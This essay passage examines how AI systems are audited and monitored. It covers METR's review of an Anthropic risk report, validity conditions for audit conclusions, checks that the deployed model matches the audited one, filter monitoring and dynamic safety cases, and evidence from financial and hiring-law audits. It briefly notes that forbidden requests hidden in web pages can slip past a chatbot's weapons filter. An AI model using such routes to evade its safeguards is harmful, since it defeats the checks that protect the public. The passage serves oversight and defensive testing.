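METR accepted the claim that the risk was very low but rejected the claim that Anthropic's report had shown it, so the headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be accurate but misleading. In accounting terms, the result would be close to an unqualified conclusion on the first claim and an adverse one on the second. METR avoided this confusion in the review itself by rating each major claim separately for its reasoning, its information and METR's agreement with it, a format that auditors could usefully copy.

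METR assigned no formal assurance level. Since it relied so much on documents and answers from Anthropic, the review seems closest to AAL-1.

### When a conclusion expires

METR published its review on May 8, about three months after Anthropic's report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither document covered. The conclusion about Opus 4.6 could still be right, but it didn't help readers who wanted to know about Anthropic's most capable model.

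Another part of the February report turned out to be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed this eleven-month gap on August 14. The company had not noticed it earlier, and retroactively downgraded its February verdict on non-novel chemical and biological weapons, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. METR had not reviewed the sections on those weapons, so this was not a failure of its review, but anyone who had taken the review as an endorsement of the whole report would have been mistaken.

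A conclusion can prove wrong because new facts emerge about the period the auditor examined, as with these filters, or go out of date because the system changes afterwards. Under ISAE 3000, auditors who learn of a fact that might have led them to amend the report must respond appropriately, but they have no duty to keep checking after the report date. For later changes, the standard suggests warning readers that past results may not apply to future periods.

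That division of labour is reasonable for a company's annual accounts, but a developer can change a chatbot many times between annual audits. Even a new report can be somewhat out of date. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the August report covered events only up to July 15, and that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

An auditor can deal with later changes by listing *validity conditions*, the facts that have to stay true for the conclusion to hold. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the model version, the safety settings and the way people reach the system, along with the changes that would require another look. For the chatbot, the list might include these changes:

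| Change | Why the conclusion may no longer hold | What the auditor would do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | A more capable model may understand coded requests that the old one could not answer. | Send new disguised requests to the filter and model together |
| A less sensitive filter | Requests that the filter only just blocked may now get through. | Recheck the scores from the earlier test, then send new requests |
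| A new tool, such as web browsing | A forbidden request may reach the model inside a web page that the filter never reads. | Hide test requests in pages and files |
| A new contractor for account reviews | The new reviewers may lack training or work differently. | Check their training and a new sample of reviews |

Some of these checks take only minutes. If the auditor kept the filter's score for each of the original 300 test requests, they can work out which ones would get through at the new setting. Even one would raise the highest miss rate the auditor can't rule out from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, which is too high to support the developer's claim.

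A developer may also want a conclusion to cover models it hasn't built yet. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in its report that its assessment of sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the assessment for every minor update. But someone still has to check whether each new model falls within the scope, and the developer has an interest in deciding that it does.

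Not every change should void a conclusion. If correcting a spelling mistake in the chatbot's menu led to a new audit, developers would soon ignore the conditions. Brundage and colleagues warn against overreacting, and note that experts haven't yet agreed how large a change in an AI system has to be before it matters. Until they do, the auditor and developer should agree in advance which changes void the conclusion, and give it an expiry date in case a change goes unnoticed.

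### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

Validity conditions are of little use if the developer showed the auditor a different system from the one it offers the public, which can easily happen by accident.

An auditor with inside access can compute a hash of the model's weights on the machines that serve the public and compare it with the hash of the audited copy. A match shows only that the weights are the same, so the auditor has to compare the filter, the developer's instructions to the model, and the tools separately.

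From outside, the auditor can compare the audited copy's behaviour with the public chatbot's. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures, which allow for the fact that a model may answer the same question in different ways. Suppose the audited copy begins its answer to a certain question with "Certainly" in 140 of 200 tries, but the public chatbot does so in only 100 of 200. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference, so the two systems probably differ. They could have different weights or just different instructions about tone, and the auditor would have to ask which.

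Developers may also send different users to different models, or change how they route users at certain times of day. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison from several ordinary accounts, at various times and without notice.

### Monitoring and dynamic safety cases

Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. They suggest a thorough review of slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of settings and behaviour.

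For the account reviews, useful indicators would include the typical time reviewers spend on an account and the age of the oldest unopened flag. For the filter, the developer could track the number of flags per day. A fall from 66 to 20 might mean that the filter had weakened or that fewer people were asking about weapons. The auditor can therefore use an indicator like this to decide when to investigate, but would need more evidence to draw a conclusion.

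The developer could also send the filter 20 test requests every day. This would reveal a complete failure within a day but would be a poor way to spot a small decline. If the filter missed 2 percent of such requests, the chance of at least one miss in a week would be 94 percent, but at an acceptable miss rate of 1 percent it would still be 76 percent. An alarm after every miss would therefore go off most weeks even if the filter hadn't changed.

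The most useful indicator may be a simple comparison between the number of exchanges the developer's models handled and the number its filter checked. Any large difference means that some traffic is bypassing the filter. This comparison would probably have revealed Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered exchanges much sooner, as long as the count of exchanges handled included the contractors' traffic.

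In a *dynamic safety case*, the developer connects indicators like these to the claims that depend on them. Suppose the filter's case includes the claim that its settings are the same as in the July test. Software compares the settings with the July record every hour. If they differ, it marks that claim and every claim that relies on it as unsupported, and alerts the developer and the auditor. A person then decides whether to restore the old settings, test the new ones or take the chatbot offline.

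Such a case can respond only to changes that somebody thought to monitor. If the software watched only the public chatbot, a new product with no filter wouldn't trigger an alert. The people who receive the alerts also need the authority to act on them, and the auditor should be able to tell the public when a conclusion no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could run a public tracker of each company's latest audit conclusions, updated after material changes.

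Software can track accepted doubts in the same way. For example, the head of safety accepted the doubt about requests spread over several chats only until October 31. If nobody has renewed that acceptance by November 1, the software should mark the doubt as open again, because the developer no longer has a current justification for keeping the chatbot online despite that doubt.

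## What is known about whether audits and assurance cases work

There is no well-supported answer to whether the chatbot developer's assurance case or audit will make the chatbot safer. Most of the research measures paperwork, such as whether auditors collected enough evidence or whether companies published the required documents. A few studies describe faults that an audit uncovered, but hardly any measure harm. Good paperwork doesn't guarantee less harm, since the chatbot's auditor could file perfect working papers without noticing that reviewers closed each account after ten seconds.

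The Gujarat experiment is a rare exception because researchers measured the pollution itself and found that it fell. But the experiment compared two ways of choosing, paying and checking auditors. Every plant had some kind of audit, so the results don't show how much more they would have polluted without audits.

### Assurance cases

NASA sponsored two reports on the subject. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples of assurance cases in use and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they identified seven claims in favour of assurance cases:

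- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They help with modern problems in certification.
- They are an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

Most of these claims concern how well a company organises its work and satisfies a regulator. None is directly about whether fewer people get hurt. The first comes closest, but it would be hard to disprove, because a supporter could say that assurance cases were unsuitable wherever they failed.

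The evidence for the claims is weak. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, point out in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that the 2017 report relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and that the literature contained very little systematic research. They regard accounts of big projects that succeeded with a safety case as little more than detailed anecdotes. Practitioners' opinions, which are often positive, are some evidence, but writing a safety case could convince engineers of its value whether or not it makes the system safer.

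Industries that require safety cases ought to provide better evidence, because regulators can count accidents before and after the requirement. Britain's offshore industry has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since its safety case regulations came into force in 1993. But such disasters are rare anyway. Suppose that, without safety cases, one would happen every 30 years on average. The chance of none in 33 years would still be

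e^(−33/30) ≈ 0.33

or one in three. Britain also moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to another regulator in the early 1990s, and operators had just seen how much a disaster could cost them. Any of these changes could have made platforms safer. They affected the whole industry, so there is no obvious group of platforms to compare. Gas leaks are more common than explosions and would give researchers more to count, but it would still be hard to separate the causes.

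Hospitals might be a better place to test safety cases, since they have many similar wards, and medication errors are common enough to count. A health service could require safety cases on randomly chosen wards and compare their medication errors with those on other wards. Sujan and colleagues, whose review of safety cases was meant to help health care providers decide whether to adopt them, also noted the lack of empirical evaluation.

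Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases could make things worse even if they cost nothing, because they encourage confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to look for ways their system could be dangerous. She also objected that supporters had published plenty of advice on how to write safety cases but no good data on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

Both critics and defenders of safety cases can cite the Nimrod inquiry. It blamed the assumption that the aircraft was safe, but it also found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

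Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. On the lack of evidence that safety cases work, they reply that most other safety methods haven't been shown to work either. Few real safety cases are public, companies can't easily share data, and senior managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice to compare the results. They argue that the useful question is whether and when a safety case is better than alternatives such as following a detailed technical standard.

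This is a fair reply to anyone who says safety cases have failed. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to require one from every AI developer, because a lack of evidence for the alternatives isn't a reason to prefer safety cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also want researchers to find out how safety cases help, if they do. Safety cases might help because writing one makes engineers understand their own system better. If so, a developer that had a language model write its safety case might get a tidier document but lose most of the benefit.

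### Inspections of financial audits

Financial auditing has much better data because an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), regularly inspects the auditors of listed companies. In 2025 it inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 23 percent of those audits, down from 38 percent in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

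The PCAOB calls these Part I.A deficiencies, meaning the auditor signed an opinion without obtaining enough suitable evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
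| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

The rate was much higher, at 58 percent, for firms outside the United States that belong to no global network. The PCAOB also found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits it selected for inspection in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

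The PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky and only some at random, so the share of all American audits that are deficient is probably lower than 23 percent. However, inspectors examine only parts of each audit and will miss some faults.

A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes that only one of 312 inspected audits led to a restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts. The 312 appear to be the audits inspected at the six largest firms, where 39 audits were deficient. So the accounts may well be right in most deficient audits. But a company restates its accounts only if somebody finds the error, and an auditor who didn't check the stock in a warehouse can't know whether the figure for it was right.

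The deficiency rate therefore measures how well auditors support their opinions. It doesn't count false accounts, and it is an even less direct measure of investors' losses.

The sudden improvement in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The four biggest firms' combined rate fell from 20 to 8 percent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce a fall this large only about once in 14,000 times. Earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. The post suggests that the inspections may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to cut staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so the board may have removed some findings at their request.

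The post admits this is speculation. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the PCAOB says it is still working out what caused the improvement. But elsewhere, inspectors have found problems in more audits of listed companies since 2022, according to a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions reported in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. This is weak evidence against a general improvement in auditing, though American firms alone could have improved.

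The published rates can't show whether auditors became stricter, because more lenient inspectors would also lower the rates. For a fairer comparison, one team of inspectors could re-examine a random sample of audits from both years without knowing which findings the PCAOB had published.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to carry out and publish such audits of commercial products.

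The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, for example, the *impact ratio* for women is 24/30, or 0.8. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may be a sign of discrimination. The audit is narrow, because a tool that unfairly rejected older or disabled applicants could still do well on it.

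For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found that 18, fewer than 5 percent, had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices that the law requires for job applicants. Nobody can work out the true compliance rate from these figures, because the law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer has a lot of freedom to decide whether its own tool does. An employer that posted nothing might have no such tool, might have concluded that the law doesn't cover the one it has, or might be breaking the law.

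Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may do well on this measure, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool. If employers do this, the public sees mainly the good results.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate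 reviews of the bias audits among the causes. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The 17 are only potential violations, but the gap between 17 and one is large enough to suggest that the agency's reviews were poor. As in Gujarat, the problem came to light because someone else repeated the check. These figures concern paperwork and enforcement, so they don't show whether hiring in New York became fairer.

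### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires broader audits. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor judges whether the company met its duties under the Act and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A company whose report is not "positive" has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't.

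Some of these duties are much harder to audit than an impact ratio. For example, platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a platform's measures against election misinformation meet that description.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. They are evidence about compliance, but the number of negative opinions would be a poor measure of whether the audits work, because a high number could mean that platforms behave badly, that auditors are strict, or both. Better evidence would be a platform fixing a problem after receiving a negative opinion, provided that somebody checked the fix.

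Finding out whether the audits reduce harm will be even harder, because the largest platforms became subject to the audits and the duties at about the same time. If illegal content became less common afterwards, the duties alone might be the cause. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, although the Act forbids fees that depend on the result.

### Trials of AI assurance frameworks

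Many people have proposed methods for checking AI systems, but few have tested them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

Their own framework has had some early tests. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a report template and a *maturity matrix*, a table for grading each stage of an AI project from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". An outside assessor grades both the development process and the results.

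The researchers tried it on two systems. The first was a document-tagging tool that a large private firm had already abandoned. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

The interviews did uncover problems. The firm's leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and pushed the tagging tool forward with little evidence that it was technically feasible. Its developers hadn't properly consulted the intended users and ended up, as one participant put it, "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

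The trials detected faults, which makes them more useful than evidence about paperwork. But they had no comparison group, and eleven long interviews about two troubled projects would probably have uncovered some problems whatever the researchers asked. Nobody knows how many problems they missed. The researchers also developed the matrix from the first project and revised their questions before the second, so the trials were partly a way of designing the framework.

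They didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the part of the framework that grades results was largely untested. In a chatbot audit, the equivalent would be interviewing the reviewers without reading the review log.

Six experts also gave their opinions of the framework after a ten-minute presentation. They were mostly favourable, but none of them had used the framework, and the researchers had found them through professional contacts and referrals. One expert thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI systems, the kind most chatbots run on. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

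Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study lasting several years. Part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, one of the four biggest audit firms, which could profit from a market for this kind of work. They are open about the limits of the trials, which makes the funding less of a concern.

### How far the results carry over to AI

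The Gujarat findings about auditors' incentives probably apply best to AI audits, because AI developers also choose and pay their auditors, though the size of the effect may differ.

The PCAOB's percentages can't be applied to AI audits, but they should lower expectations for them. American financial auditors have detailed standards, professional licences and regular inspections, and inspectors still found that many lacked enough evidence. AI auditors have little of this so far, so it would be surprising if their early audits were better. Nobody can calculate a comparable deficiency rate for AI audits yet, because inspectors would first need a standard for how much evidence is enough.

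Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The dispute over the 2025 results is a good reason to make such a body publish how it selects audits and how many draft findings it drops, since outsiders would otherwise have to trust its deficiency rates without being able to check them.

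New York's experience is the closest comparison to AI auditing, and Illinois's law avoids part of the problem found there. It uses annual revenue and computing power to determine which developers need an audit, so developers have less discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Few companies are that large, so a missing report should be easy to notice. But developers could still weaken the promises that their auditors will check.

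Evidence from other industries is least helpful for judging whether audits and assurance cases reduce harm from AI. An oil platform explosion is widely reported, and false accounts often come to light when the company runs out of money, but a developer may never find out that its chatbot helped someone make a weapon. Serious attacks may also be so rare that several years without one would prove little, as is true of major offshore accidents. For now, researchers will learn more by counting the faults that audits and assurance cases uncover.

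AI developers can test assurance cases by experiment more easily than oil companies can, because software is much cheaper to copy than an oil platform. A developer could plant the same 20 faults in several copies of its chatbot's controls and past review records, and give each copy to a different team. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would write an assurance case, and the others would spend the same number of hours on ordinary testing. Counting the planted faults each team found would compare the two methods directly, which interviews with practitioners cannot do.
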